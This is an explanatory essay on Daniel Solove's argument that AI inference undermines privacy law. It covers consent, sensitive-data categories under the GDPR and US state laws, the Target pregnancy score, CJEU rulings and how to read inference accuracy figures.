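# Daniel Solove on AI inference and privacy law

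## What does Solove argue, and which laws is he arguing about?

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that artificial intelligence undermines privacy law through inference, which means deriving a new fact or estimate about a person from other data. His most recent statement of the argument, the short October 2026 essay *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, describes two kinds of damage. Most privacy laws require an organisation to tell people what data it collects about them, then let them agree or refuse. If the organisation can use an algorithm to learn things from that data that its notice did not mention, people have given away more than they agreed to. Many laws also give stricter protection to data about certain subjects, such as health and religion. But an algorithm can infer health conditions from supermarket purchases, and religion from what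 people eat and wear, so Solove thinks it has become nearly impossible to say which data belongs in the protected group.

Solove concludes that privacy laws are "in a bind" whether or not they recognise inferences. If a law ignores them, a company that would need a customer's consent to ask about her health can infer it from her shopping without her consent. If the law protects any data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact, nearly all data about people falls under the strict rules, and most organisations are already breaking them. Better notices would not easily solve this, because a company cannot warn customers about inferences that nobody yet knows an algorithm can make.

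The essay draws together two longer law review articles. In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), Solove argued against sorting data into sensitive and ordinary kinds, and proposed that protection should depend on harm and risk instead. *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2025) surveys the whole field, from the bulk copying of websites to automated decisions. Only about five of its seventy-odd pages cover inference, under the heading "data generation", Solove's name for the personal data and other content that AI produces, as opposed to data gathered from or about people. There he argues that inference defeats limits on collection.

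Solove's arguments build on a long career in privacy. His curriculum vitae lists privacy articles going back to 2001 (Solove, 2025). He was also a reporter, or lead drafter, for the data privacy principles of the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that publishes influential restatements of US law. His company, TeachPrivacy, sells privacy training to organisations. Justin Hendrix, the editor of the non-profit Tech Policy Press, describes Solove's 2025 book *On Privacy and Technology* as a synthesis of twenty-five years of thinking.

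### An old problem made worse

Solove's argument rests on what he calls the aggregation effect, which means that many small pieces of data reveal more together than each does alone. For example, someone could learn little about a shopper from one grocery receipt, but might learn a good deal about the shopper's health, income and household from two years of receipts, a postal code and a fitness tracker log. Solove used the word "aggregation" in the title of a 2002 article on public records and set out the effect in his book *The Digital Person* (2004), well before machine learning was widely discussed.

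Aggregation has been difficult for the law to handle from the start, because many privacy laws treat data as private only if a person has kept it hidden. Solove calls this the "secrecy paradigm". In ordinary life, people rely on a weaker protection than secrecy: facts about them are hard to find because they are scattered across court files, websites and neighbours' memories. Anyone who collects those facts in one place removes that protection, even if none of the facts were secret.

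In Solove's account, AI does the same thing with more data, more computing power and better analytics. He notes that machine learning has been in development since a 1943 paper on neural networks, and that marketers only later relabelled it "AI". He warns against "AI exceptionalism", his term for treating AI's privacy problems as so different that people fail to recognise them as enhanced versions of existing ones. He worries that a legislature that sees AI as a separate issue will pass an AI statute and leave its privacy statutes unchanged, which he likens to adding a storey to a building with an unsound foundation. He takes no position on whether to fix privacy law through new laws or amendments to old ones.

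The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Solove quotes, argues that privacy experts lack the expertise to make policy outside their own field and will make serious mistakes if they try. Solove replies that AI's privacy problems come from the gathering and processing of personal data, which privacy law has always dealt with. This seems right for inference, since a retailer that works out which of its customers are ill is processing data about them. It is less obviously right for some other items in his survey, such as fraud committed with AI-generated text.

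There is some tension between "nothing new here" and Solove's view that inference requires a complete overhaul of the law, but his 2026 essay eases it. He writes that humans could make some inferences themselves, if crudely, such as guessing a person's religion from her neighbourhood. Algorithms make these faster and more precisely. But they also find patterns that humans do not see at all, which looks like more than a change of degree. Even a cautious person who avoids disclosing what she knows to be revealing can't guard against a correlation nobody has noticed. Alicia Solow-Niederman, a law professor who coined the term "inference economy" for businesses that run on such findings, observes that people can no longer tell which parts of their data need protecting.

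### Personal data and the individual control model

Nearly all the laws Solove discusses apply only to personal data, meaning information relating to a person who is identified or could be identified. The "could be identified" part comes from European law, whereas many older US laws covered only data that already identified someone. In an undated post for TeachPrivacy, Solove describes how US states adopted the broader European definition, beginning with the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018. Under that definition, a record without a name can still be personal data if someone could combine it with other records to work out whose it is, so in this sense the definition already includes the aggregation effect.

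Most privacy laws protect personal data through what Solove calls the individual control model, which relies on people to look after their own interests using notice, consent and rights over their data.

In the United States the traditional form is "notice and choice". A company posts a notice saying what data it collects, how it uses that data and who receives it. A customer who dislikes the terms can opt out of certain uses or go to another company. If she does nothing, the law assumes that she has consented. Some US statutes require more. Under the federal children's privacy law, for example, parents must actively agree before a company collects their children's data.

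Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, consent counts only if a person opts in by a clear affirmative act, so silence is not enough. The GDPR also gives people the right to see, correct, and erase their data, move it to another provider, object to some uses, and challenge automated decisions. Many US states have since copied several of these rights, adding them to notice and choice.

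Under the GDPR, consent is one of several legal grounds for using ordinary personal data, and a company can often rely on another. The 2026 essay says that the GDPR "requires opt-in", which comes close to describing it as a law of consent alone. The regulation also places duties directly on organisations, such as assessing the impact of risky processing and collecting no more data than they need. Solove acknowledges these duties in the 2025 article and credits the GDPR with going beyond individual control. But he complains that many of the duties exist mainly to serve individual rights, and that companies often carry them out only superficially, a finding he takes from the law professor Ari Waldman.

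Solove's first objection to the control model itself is that people don't have time to manage their privacy. He cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every privacy notice a person encounters would take more than 200 hours a year, and thousands of companies hold data about any given person. Opt-in consent does not help much. A study of software contracts by Florencia Marotta-Wurgler found that making people click "I agree" beside the terms raised readership by only one percent. Solove considers express consent far better than treating silence as consent, but still largely a fiction.

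Most people also lack the expertise to judge whether handing over some data is risky. A person would need a data scientist's training to understand the algorithms that will process it, and access to the company's files to examine the data used to train them. Seeing her own record would not be enough, because an algorithm draws conclusions about her by comparing her with millions of others, and the company cannot show her those people's data without violating their privacy.

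Rights over one's own record also do not change the system that uses the record. Solove's example is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the US law on credit files. It lets people correct errors in their file but gives them no say in how the agencies judge creditworthiness from a correct file. He argues that privacy laws end up giving people endless chores, and that when people fail to do these chores, others blame them for not caring about privacy.

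One episode Solove recounts partly supports the use of privacy notices. In 2023 the video-call company Zoom changed its notice so that users consented to the use of certain data "for any purpose", including training AI, but it backed down after the public noticed. Hardly any users probably protected themselves by reading the notice, so the case doesn't support relying on consent. But it shows that critics can use a published notice to hold a company to account even when the consent attached to it is worthless. Daniel Susser, another scholar Solove relies on, has defended privacy disclosures on much the same grounds.

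Most of these objections do not depend on AI. Solove made the core argument in a 2013 article, "Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma", and has kept returning to it. His *Highlights 2024 Privacy and AI Scholarship* summarises two later pieces. One proposes "murky consent", under which clicking an accept button would give a company only a weak and restricted licence to use data. The other, written with the law professor Woodrow Hartzog, argues that the law can't empower individuals within a system that makes them powerless, and should control the use of data by other means.

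The older objections would apply little, if at all, to a customer with unlimited time and a doctorate in statistics who read every notice to the end. The inference objection would still apply to her, because a notice that lists the data a company collects may omit what the company will later infer from it.

### Sensitive data and the GDPR's two hurdles

Sensitive data means the kinds of personal data that a law protects more strongly than others. EU law calls them special categories. The GDPR's list covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data and biometric data.

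The practical effect of being on the list comes from the way two articles of the GDPR work together. Article 6 applies to all personal data. An organisation needs at least one of six lawful bases before it may process anything:

- the person's consent
- necessity for a contract with the person
- necessity for complying with a legal obligation
- necessity for protecting someone's vital interests
- necessity for a task in the public interest
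- necessity for "legitimate interests" that the person's own interests and rights do not override

The last of these is the flexible one, as it does not require consent, only that the organisation's purposes be weighed against the person's rights. Solove considers it the most plausible basis for gathering data to train AI, though by no means a certain one.

Article 9 also prohibits processing the special categories of data unless an exception applies. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a data policy think tank, counts this among the most conservative frameworks anywhere (CIPL, 2025). The exceptions include explicit consent, certain needs of employment law and medical care, legal claims, data that the person has manifestly made public, and substantial public interests laid down in legislation. Legitimate interests and necessity for a contract are not exceptions.

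Suppose a supermarket with a loyalty card wants to study past purchases to stock its shelves better. It can argue under Article 6 that it has a legitimate interest in doing so and that the harm to customers is slight, and it may well be right. If it then wants to mark which cardholders have diabetes so it can send them offers, the same argument is not enough, because a record of who has diabetes is health data and Article 9 applies as well. The supermarket is not treating patients, defending a lawsuit or carrying out a public task, so it needs explicit consent, as commercial businesses often do.

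How the law classifies a piece of data therefore matters a great deal. If the purchase records themselves count as health data because someone could infer diabetes from them, the supermarket loses its easy legal basis for using them even to stock shelves.

### The American states

US federal law has no counterpart to Article 9. CIPL notes that federal law does not define sensitive data for data processing in general, though several states define it themselves. Solove reports that all the new state consumer privacy laws recognise the concept. He calls this a triumph for the European approach but also a pity, because he thinks the concept is unworkable.

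States regulate the use of sensitive data differently. Under California's CCPA, as voters amended it in 2020, a business may use a person's sensitive data until she objects, and must then limit itself to permitted purposes, such as supplying the goods or services she asked for. Virginia and Colorado require a business to get her consent before it processes sensitive data at all. So if she never changes a privacy setting, a business can use her sensitive data in California but not in Virginia or Colorado. Where the line between sensitive and ordinary data is blurred, a mistake also does more harm under the consent rule. A Californian business that wrongly treats data as ordinary has failed to offer or honour a choice that few people exercise, whereas a Virginian business that does so had no right to process the data in the first place.

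This split between opting out and opting in was still in place when Solove wrote in October 2026. According to Law360's *Top Privacy And AI Developments Of 2026* (2026), states resumed adding privacy laws in the first half of that year. Legislatures have also been lengthening their lists of sensitive data, most recently with neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) finds many of the new definitions too narrow because they cover the central nervous system and leave out the peripheral nerves. He argues that even a wider definition would be inadequate, because lawmakers added the category to protect people's thoughts, and companies can now learn much about a person's mental life from data that has nothing to do with neurons.

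## How does inference get around rules on collecting data?

Restricting the collection of neural data achieves little if companies can learn the same things from data they already hold. Solove thinks this is true of limits on collection in general. Many privacy laws allow an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for purposes it has defined, but an organisation can obey that limit and still infer facts it did not collect. Solove concludes in his 2025 article that such limits become "somewhat illusory", and that companies mislead people when they claim to collect little.

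Inference also gets around notice and consent, because a customer never had a chance to refuse what a company later infers about her. Solove argues that it makes no difference to her whether the company collected the fact or inferred it, because either way it knows something she did not agree to tell. He therefore wants the law to treat inferred data "on an equal footing with collected data". In the 2026 essay, he calls consent under these conditions "a farce".

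Putting inferred data on an equal footing with collected data is a fairly modest demand. Solove thinks notice and consent already fail for collected data, so extending them to inferences wouldn't be enough for him. Equal footing is probably best read as a way to close a loophole, whatever rules the law adopts.

### Target's pregnancy score

Solove's main example in both works is the US retail chain Target. The journalist Charles Duhigg reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (2012) that in 2002, two marketing employees asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, whether he could identify pregnant customers even if they did not want Target to know. Target hoped to win these customers over before they started buying baby products.

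Pole's team studied how shopping changed among expectant mothers who had told Target about their pregnancies through its baby registry. According to the passages of Duhigg's account that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, these women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc sometime in the first twenty weeks. Purchases of scent-free soap, large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the birth was near. Each purchase means little alone, but Pole found about 25 products that together let him give each shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score, an example of the aggregation effect.

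Target could give a pregnancy score to a woman who had never joined its baby registry, because it had learned the pattern from other women's data. In *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, Solow-Niederman (2022) argues that privacy laws built on individual control can't cope with this kind of inference. A shopper can decline to tell Target that she is pregnant, but she can't control the disclosures by thousands of other customers that allow Target to guess.

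MPR News' *What companies know about your shopping habits* (2012) reprints the best-known part of the story, an anecdote about a father who complained to a Target manager that his daughter, still in high school, had received coupons for baby clothes and cribs. The manager apologised, and phoned a few days later to apologise again. By then the father had talked to his daughter and learned that she was due in August.

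There are reasons to doubt what this anecdote shows. In *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, Piatetsky (2014) traces its fame to a Forbes headline that Target had worked out a teenager's pregnancy before her father did. The Forbes article only reported on Duhigg's, which reported on work that a Target statistician had presented at a conference in 2010. Piatetsky treats the episode as an example of how unsubstantiated assumptions turn into myths about prediction. *Report 1546* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, says only that Target "allegedly" predicted the pregnancy correctly.

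The evidence that Target built a scoring model is fairly good, since it comes from the company's own statistician, but the evidence that the model picked out this girl is poor. Even if the father's complaint happened as described, Target may have sent the same coupons to many households, and a retailer that mailed them at random would sometimes reach a pregnant teenager. Solove repeats the anecdote without mentioning these doubts. His argument does not depend on it, because a company that scores its customers for pregnancy without telling them has already gone beyond what its privacy notice disclosed, whether or not a particular score is right.

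The Target case gives less support to another of Solove's points, that a company can't warn people about inferences nobody has thought of yet. Target's marketers knew what they were looking for, so a law could have required the company to tell customers before it began, although few would have read the notice.

### Getting around a ban: the genetic information act

Some laws go beyond notice and consent and forbid certain people from obtaining or using certain facts. Solove worries that AI will allow "end-runs" around these laws, in which someone infers a fact that the law would stop them from getting directly. His examples include legal privilege, which keeps what a client tells her lawyer out of court even if it would establish the truth, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA), a US federal law of 2008. Under GINA, an employer may not "request, require, or purchase" genetic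 information about employees or their relatives, with some exceptions.

Suppose an employer runs data from a staff fitness programme through a model, which estimates that one employee is likely to develop an inherited heart condition. The employer has not asked her for genetic information, demanded it or bought it. Solove does not discuss how GINA would apply here, and the answer depends on exactly what the model infers.

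GINA defines genetic information as information about a person's genetic tests, family members' genetic tests, and diseases that have appeared in family members. An estimate that the employee herself will fall ill does not fit easily into any of these categories, so the employer could argue that it never held genetic information. But if the model inferred that her mother had the condition, that would probably count, because it is information about a disease in the family. GINA separately bans discrimination based on genetic information, regardless of how the employer got it, so the employer might escape the ban on acquiring the information and still break the law by acting on it.

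GINA's ban on acquiring genetic information may also cover more than its wording suggests. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces GINA in workplaces, interprets "request" to include an internet search that is likely to turn up genetic information. Running a model designed to reveal such information seems similar to running such a search.

On this reading, the kind of inference Solove describes can get around part of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA). The law doesn't stop an employer from predicting an employee's own future health, but it mostly does stop one from inferring family history. Solove proposes limits on using inferred data to get around rules on confidential data. These limits would close the gap in the law, but they would be hard to enforce because an employee who misses a promotion can't see the prediction behind it.

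Solove takes another example from the law professor Charlotte Tschider. The CCPA and the federal health privacy law HIPAA both relax their rules for data that no longer identifies anyone. If AI can work out whom those records describe, an organisation can use the looser rules and still identify people.

### How far California's law covers inferences

Solove says many US privacy laws focus on collected data, and cites the CCPA's definition of collecting as an example. The definition lists "buying, renting, gathering, obtaining, receiving, or accessing" personal information and observing a consumer's behaviour, but does not mention deriving information. However, the same statute counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer's characteristics, behaviour, attitudes, abilities and so on.

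These two provisions seem to conflict when a consumer asks to see her data, because the CCPA lets her see what a business has "collected about" her. State Assemblymember Kevin Kiley asked California's attorney general whether that includes inferences the business generated itself. Attorney General Rob Bonta and his deputy Susan Duncan Lee said yes in *Opinion No. 20-303* (2022). They reasoned that the right covers information collected *about* the consumer, which is broader than information collected *from* her, and they treated creating an inference as one way to collect information about her.

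A business must disclose an inference only if it meets two conditions. First, the business must have drawn it from the kinds of information the statute lists, which include almost everything a company might hold. Public records count, although the business need not hand over the records themselves. Second, the business must use the inference to build a profile. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has nothing to disclose, but a shop that labels her "married", "homeowner" or "likely voter" must disclose the label.

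Target's pregnancy score would meet both conditions, so a Californian could demand to see hers. A business can refuse if it proves that the inference is a trade secret, but Bonta and Lee add that nobody had shown them a concrete example of such an inference. They distinguish the algorithm, which a company may be able to keep secret, from the algorithm's conclusions about a particular person.

California therefore gives inferred data much of the protection Solove asks for. A consumer can see an inference and stop the business from selling it, and since 2023 she has been able to ask for a correction if it is wrong. But the right to deletion covers only information the business collected *from* her. Under the distinction Bonta and Lee draw, Target could delete her purchase records on request and still keep the score it inferred from them.

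The bigger gap is that the opinion does not stop a business from making the inference. A right to see a score helps only people who suspect the score exists, and only after the company has made it. The opinion also does not bind the courts, though California judges give such opinions considerable weight.

### What the GDPR covers, and recent rulings

The GDPR regulates processing, which includes using personal data as well as collecting it. So a company needs a lawful basis for inferring something about an identifiable person, and its purpose must be compatible with those it stated when it collected the data. The criticism that limits on collection are illusory therefore applies less to laws like the GDPR than to laws that regulate only collection. But a company can still allow itself many uses of the data by stating a broad purpose such as marketing.

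The Court of Justice of the European Union also defines personal data broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, it held that opinions and assessments are personal data if they relate to a person. By that reasoning, most inferences about customers should be personal data too. People can then ask to see them, have inaccurate ones corrected, object to their use, and sometimes have them erased. Companies must always honor an objection to profiling for direct marketing. But the right to take data to another company covers only data a person has "provided", which European regulators interpret as excluding inferences.

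Two more recent rulings deal with credit scores, which are inferences about whether someone will pay. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the court held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions therefore apply to the scoring as well as to the lender's refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data to reach its result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to show it to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

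Solove supports his criticism of EU law with two quotations that are older than these rulings. In a 2019 article, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt write that inferences receive less protection than data people provide themselves. In 2008, before the GDPR existed, Mireille Hildebrandt complained that data protection law "does not know how to deal with patterns of correlated data". Both claims now look too strong for credit scoring, but they are still fair for many marketing labels, which rarely affect anyone seriously enough to count as automated decisions.

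Solove argues more convincingly that the right to correction does not work for predictions. A shopper can prove that she is not pregnant, but she can't prove that she won't default on a loan in three years, because that prediction is not yet true or false.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences" for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, or that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that the data is an acceptable basis for it, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and that the data and methods are reliable. The person concerned could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards without having to prove it false.

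Target's score might pass the reliability test, if the model was as good as Pole believed. It might also be relevant, since pregnancy predicts what people will buy. Target would have the most trouble explaining why it is acceptable to infer a woman's pregnancy from her shopping in order to sell her nappies. Existing law seldom requires a company to justify such an inference before making it.

Solove calls the proposal "a positive advancement" but "far from enough", because he again thinks AI makes too many unexpected inferences for individual control to work. This is a rather weak objection to the proposal itself, which puts the initial burden of justification on the company. A regulator could check that justification even if no customer had read a notice. The objection is stronger against the right to challenge an inference afterwards, since people can't challenge an inference they don't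 know about.

Large language models create another difficulty for both this right and equal footing. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, a student essay for Tech Policy Press, describes a test in which researchers gave GPT-4 a Reddit comment complaining about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". The model correctly placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre. Nobody had built a system for locating Reddit users, so there was no obvious point at which a company should have justified the inference, and the company need not have stored any record for the writer to see or correct.

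Recent US federal privacy proposals have extended their definitions to inferred data, as Solove would want. Ogbogu considers this necessary but not sufficient, and recommends that organisations also audit what their models can infer. That seems sensible for widely used models, although there are so many possible inferences that an audit could only test a sample.

### Fabricated content and simulated humans

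Solove also counts content that AI makes up as data generation. Chatbots generate false claims about real people, as when ChatGPT stated that a law professor had committed sexual harassment. People also use AI to make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings, and Solove notes that the victims of deepfake pornography are mostly women. Criminals use the same technology for fraud. In one case he describes, callers used an AI imitation of a daughter's voice to beg her mother for help, and demanded a million dollars.

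Deepfakes and accusations invented by chatbots work differently from inference. A company that infers a pregnancy is trying to learn something true that the customer has not told it. Someone who makes a deepfake isn't trying to learn anything, and the result can humiliate the victim even if every viewer knows it is fake. Making a deepfake also doesn't get around a limit on collection, because a few public photographs may be enough. An invented accusation is the closest to inference because it also attaches a new claim to a real person, and a right to correction at least addresses the false claim.

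Simulated humans have even less to do with inference. Solove worries that people may mistake a chatbot for a person, or become attached to it even when they know what it is. Either can happen without the chatbot holding or revealing any fact about its user. Solove wants the law to require disclosure, but doubts that disclosure is enough. *Expanding the paradigm* (Zeide, 2025), a survey of generative AI and US privacy law, treats profiling by inference and synthetic media as separate problems. That division seems clearer, since treating inferred data like collected data would not help the mother who received the fake call.

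### Three objections to regulating inference

The law scholar Jeffrey Skopek argues in *Untangling Privacy* (2020) that inferring a fact from lawfully held data does not normally violate anyone's privacy. He distinguishes losing privacy, which depends on what others learn about a person, from having it violated, which depends on how they learn it. If a colleague reads a woman's diary and learns that she is ill, she suffers both. If he works it out from her absences, she loses some privacy, but he does not violate her rights. One of Skopek's own cases is an employer who rejects an applicant because of a health trait inferred from non-health data. He thinks it is often a mistake to call such cases privacy violations, and cites Solove's earlier work as an example of the view he rejects.

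In his data-generation argument, Solove says it makes no difference to a person whether a company gathered or generated a fact about her. This shows that she loses the same amount of privacy either way, but not that the company does the same wrong. GINA's ban on acquiring genetic information fits Skopek's approach in form, since it lists forbidden ways of getting the information, but its purpose is closer to Solove's concern.

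The best reply is probably that the way the inference was made was often less innocent than it looks. Target's customers gave it their purchase records to buy things, and holding data lawfully for one purpose does not make it fair to use the data for every other purpose. The GDPR's rule on compatible purposes already reflects this idea. The reply is weaker when the facts were open to everyone from the start, as the colleague's absences were.

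A different objection is that limits on inference restrict speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing drugs to doctors. The majority stated that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech" under the First Amendment. In *Is Data Speech?* (2014), the law professor Jane Bambauer argues that the Constitution should protect creating knowledge from data. On her view, a statute that forbids a retailer from inferring that a customer is pregnant would restrict something the Constitution should protect.

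But the Vermont law had singled out marketers while letting others use the same records, and the court suggested that a broader and more consistent privacy rule would be easier to defend. A statute's chances in court also depend heavily on what it does with inferences. California's rule that businesses must show people their profiles does not stop anyone from thinking or saying anything. A flat ban on certain inferences would be much more vulnerable to challenge, and Solove, who calls for equal footing, does not make clear whether he would support one.

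Eric Goldman's complaint that privacy law is devouring other fields is strongest against Solove's treatment of fabricated content. Solove wants privacy law to make the creators of AI tools responsible for restricting harmful uses. He also criticises the broad immunity that US courts give online platforms for what their users post. These are old disputes about free speech and liability online, and it's not obvious that a privacy statute is the best place to settle them.

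Putting inferences on an equal footing with collected data could also overreach. Doctors, teachers and bank fraud teams routinely draw conclusions about people, and treating each conclusion as newly collected data would require an enormous number of notices. Bonta and Lee's second condition is one way to limit this, since it excludes inferences that a business does not use to profile anyone. A shop that looks up a postal code would be exempt, but a bank that scores its customers for fraud would still have to argue for an exception.

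## Why does Solove think sensitive-data categories collapse?

Recognising inferences causes more trouble when the inferred fact is sensitive, because the stricter rules for sensitive data also apply. In *Data Is What Data Does*, Solove argues that the law has no good way to handle this.

If the law protects only data that states a diagnosis, a supermarket can evade it by inferring from loyalty-card purchases which customers have diabetes. If the law also protects data that allows such inferences, those purchase records are health data even when the supermarket uses them only to stock its shelves. Solove concludes that "nearly all personal data can be sensitive", and that most organisations are therefore breaking the law on a large scale, since few have consent or another legal exception for using sensitive data.

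Solove's wording of this claim varies in strength. In the 2024 article, he writes that nearly all personal data "arguably" *can* be sensitive. In a post for TeachPrivacy, he writes that all personal data likely *is* sensitive. In the 2026 essay, he says only that it is nearly impossible to determine which data to classify as sensitive. This last version may be the most troubling for a company trying to obey the law. If everything were sensitive, the company would at least know that it needed consent for everything. But if a record's sensitivity depends on what algorithms can infer from it, a record that was ordinary in 2020 might be sensitive in 2026, even if the company has done nothing new with it.

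### A partner's name in Lithuania

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" racial origin, political opinions and several other traits. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told StateScoop that many US states also define sensitive data by what it "reveals". What these laws cover depends on whether data "reveals" a trait only when it explicitly includes that trait, or also when someone could infer the trait from it.

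The Court of Justice of the European Union chose the broader meaning in *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including information about a spouse or partner, and Lithuania's Chief Ethics Commission published most of each declaration online. In 2018 the commission found that one of these heads, known as OT, had failed to file a declaration.

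Readers can usually deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name. According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the case, the court had to decide whether data is sensitive if it reveals sexual orientation only through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". The court held that such data is sensitive, because a narrower reading would weaken the protection Article 9 is supposed to give.

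Lawyers saw at once that the ruling could reach far beyond Lithuanian officials. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* predicted a significant impact on organisations that process personal data. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warned companies that deleting the sensitive fields from a database might not be enough, and that they would also have to check for inferences and for proxies, meaning data that stands in for a trait it correlates with, as a postal code can for race. Fox Rothschild's *Is Everything Sensitive Data* (2022) called the question in its title fair after the ruling, but advised approaching it sceptically. Taken literally, the ruling covers a wife's name on her husband's emergency contact form, since that also reveals sexual orientation.

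But a partner's name is an unusually strong clue. Anyone can draw the conclusion from that one fact with near certainty, without an algorithm. The ruling does not settle cases where the conclusion is only probable or requires a statistical model.

The court also held, under the rules for ordinary personal data rather than Article 9, that publishing partners' names went further than fighting corruption required. Anyone online could read them, and the declaration could have mentioned a partner without giving a name. The commission argued that it lacked the staff to check declarations itself, but the court did not accept this as an excuse. This holding supports Solove's view that sensitive-data categories are dispensable, because weighing the purpose of publication against the intrusion gave OT the same protection without anyone having to classify the data.

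### Later rulings and an attempt to narrow Article 9

Two later judgments make the 2022 ruling harder to read narrowly. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the court considered how Facebook collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps. It held that Article 9 applies when such data reveals sensitive information, whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to learn it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in one batch and can't separate them when it collects them, Article 9 applies to the whole batch.

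*Lindenapotheke* (2024) is closer to the supermarket example. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription, pharmacy-only medicines on Amazon. The court held that a customer's order is health data even though she may be buying for her husband or child, because there is "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for her. It did not say how high the probability must be. But an illness is easy to infer from a medicine, and neither judgment dealt with a diagnosis that only a model trained on many other people's shopping could detect.

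The European Commission came close to reversing much of this with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that it proposed in November 2025. A leaked draft would have limited most of Article 9 to data that *directly* reveals a sensitive fact, but the Commission removed this change from the final version. Newman (2025), in *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*, reports that Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, was "quite relieved".

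According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus*, the final proposal instead relaxes the limits on using sensitive data when organisations develop or deploy AI. So the Commission would keep the wide definition of sensitive data but make an exception for AI, which Solove argues has made the definition so wide.

The exception is not yet law, so the court's broad reading still stands. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text in the Council, where national governments negotiate, appeared to drop several of the Commission's other changes to the GDPR. The Council has also been revising the exceptions to Article 9, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on the package's separate AI legislation on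 7 May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). But ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) describes the GDPR amendments as still without political agreement in mid-2026.

### What the accuracy figures measure

If data is sensitive whenever it reveals a sensitive fact, it matters how well algorithms can infer such facts. The 2026 essay cites an overview of 327 studies, which lists inferable attributes ranging from age and income to health and sexual orientation. The list shows how many traits researchers have inferred with some success, but not how reliable the inferences are. Researchers are also less likely to publish failed attempts. Some studies are small. Munmun De Choudhury and colleagues, whom Solove cites, used the Facebook activity of 165 mothers to study postpartum depression.

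Solove takes his most striking figures from a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They used the Facebook likes and profiles of more than 58,000 American volunteers. For each trait, they trained a statistical model on the likes of some volunteers and tested it on others. Solove reports that they correctly inferred people's political party 85% of the time and race 95% of the time. Their figure for men's sexual orientation was 88%.

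These numbers measure how often the model can tell two people from different groups apart, not the share of people it classified correctly. Given one Democrat and one Republican picked at random, it would correctly identify the Democrat 85% of the time. This is easier than classifying a single stranger, because the pair always contains one of each, and a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. The 65% "accuracy" for drug use, which Solove also cites, is therefore not very impressive.

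The misreading is understandable, because Kosinski and his co-authors write in their abstract that the model "correctly discriminates" between the groups in these percentages of cases. They also made the task simpler than it would be in real life by including only black and white users in the race model and only Democrats and Republicans in the party model.

Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on likes that few people would think to hide. This finding supports Solove better than the percentages do.

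A model that classifies most people correctly can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. Suppose a company screens 10,000 people for a trait that 5% of them have, using a model that correctly classifies 80% of the people with the trait and 80% of those without it. The model flags 400 of the 500 people who have the trait, but it also flags 1,900 of the 9,500 who don't. Only about 17% of the flagged people have the trait. If half the population had it, 80% of the flags would be right, so the problem is much worse for a rare disease than for support of a major party.

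Whether 17% is good enough depends on the use. An advertiser may be satisfied, because a flagged person is more than three times as likely as average to have the trait and a wasted coupon costs very little. But an employer who rejected everyone on the list would be wrong about five people in six. The company could also flag only the people with the highest scores, which would usually reduce false alarms but miss more cases. So a model that is mediocre on average may still reveal a good deal about a few people.

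Language models have made inference much easier, since they need no special training for each trait. The "hook turn" test that Ogbogu describes comes from a 2023 study by Robin Staab and colleagues, who gave several models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes, such as age, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Unlike Kosinski's figure, this is the share of guesses that were correct. But the "correct" answers came from people who had read the same comments, and the researchers counted only the answers those readers felt fairly sure of. The study shows how well a model does when a careful human could also work out the answer. None of the eight attributes is on the GDPR's list of special categories, although place of birth comes close to ethnic origin.

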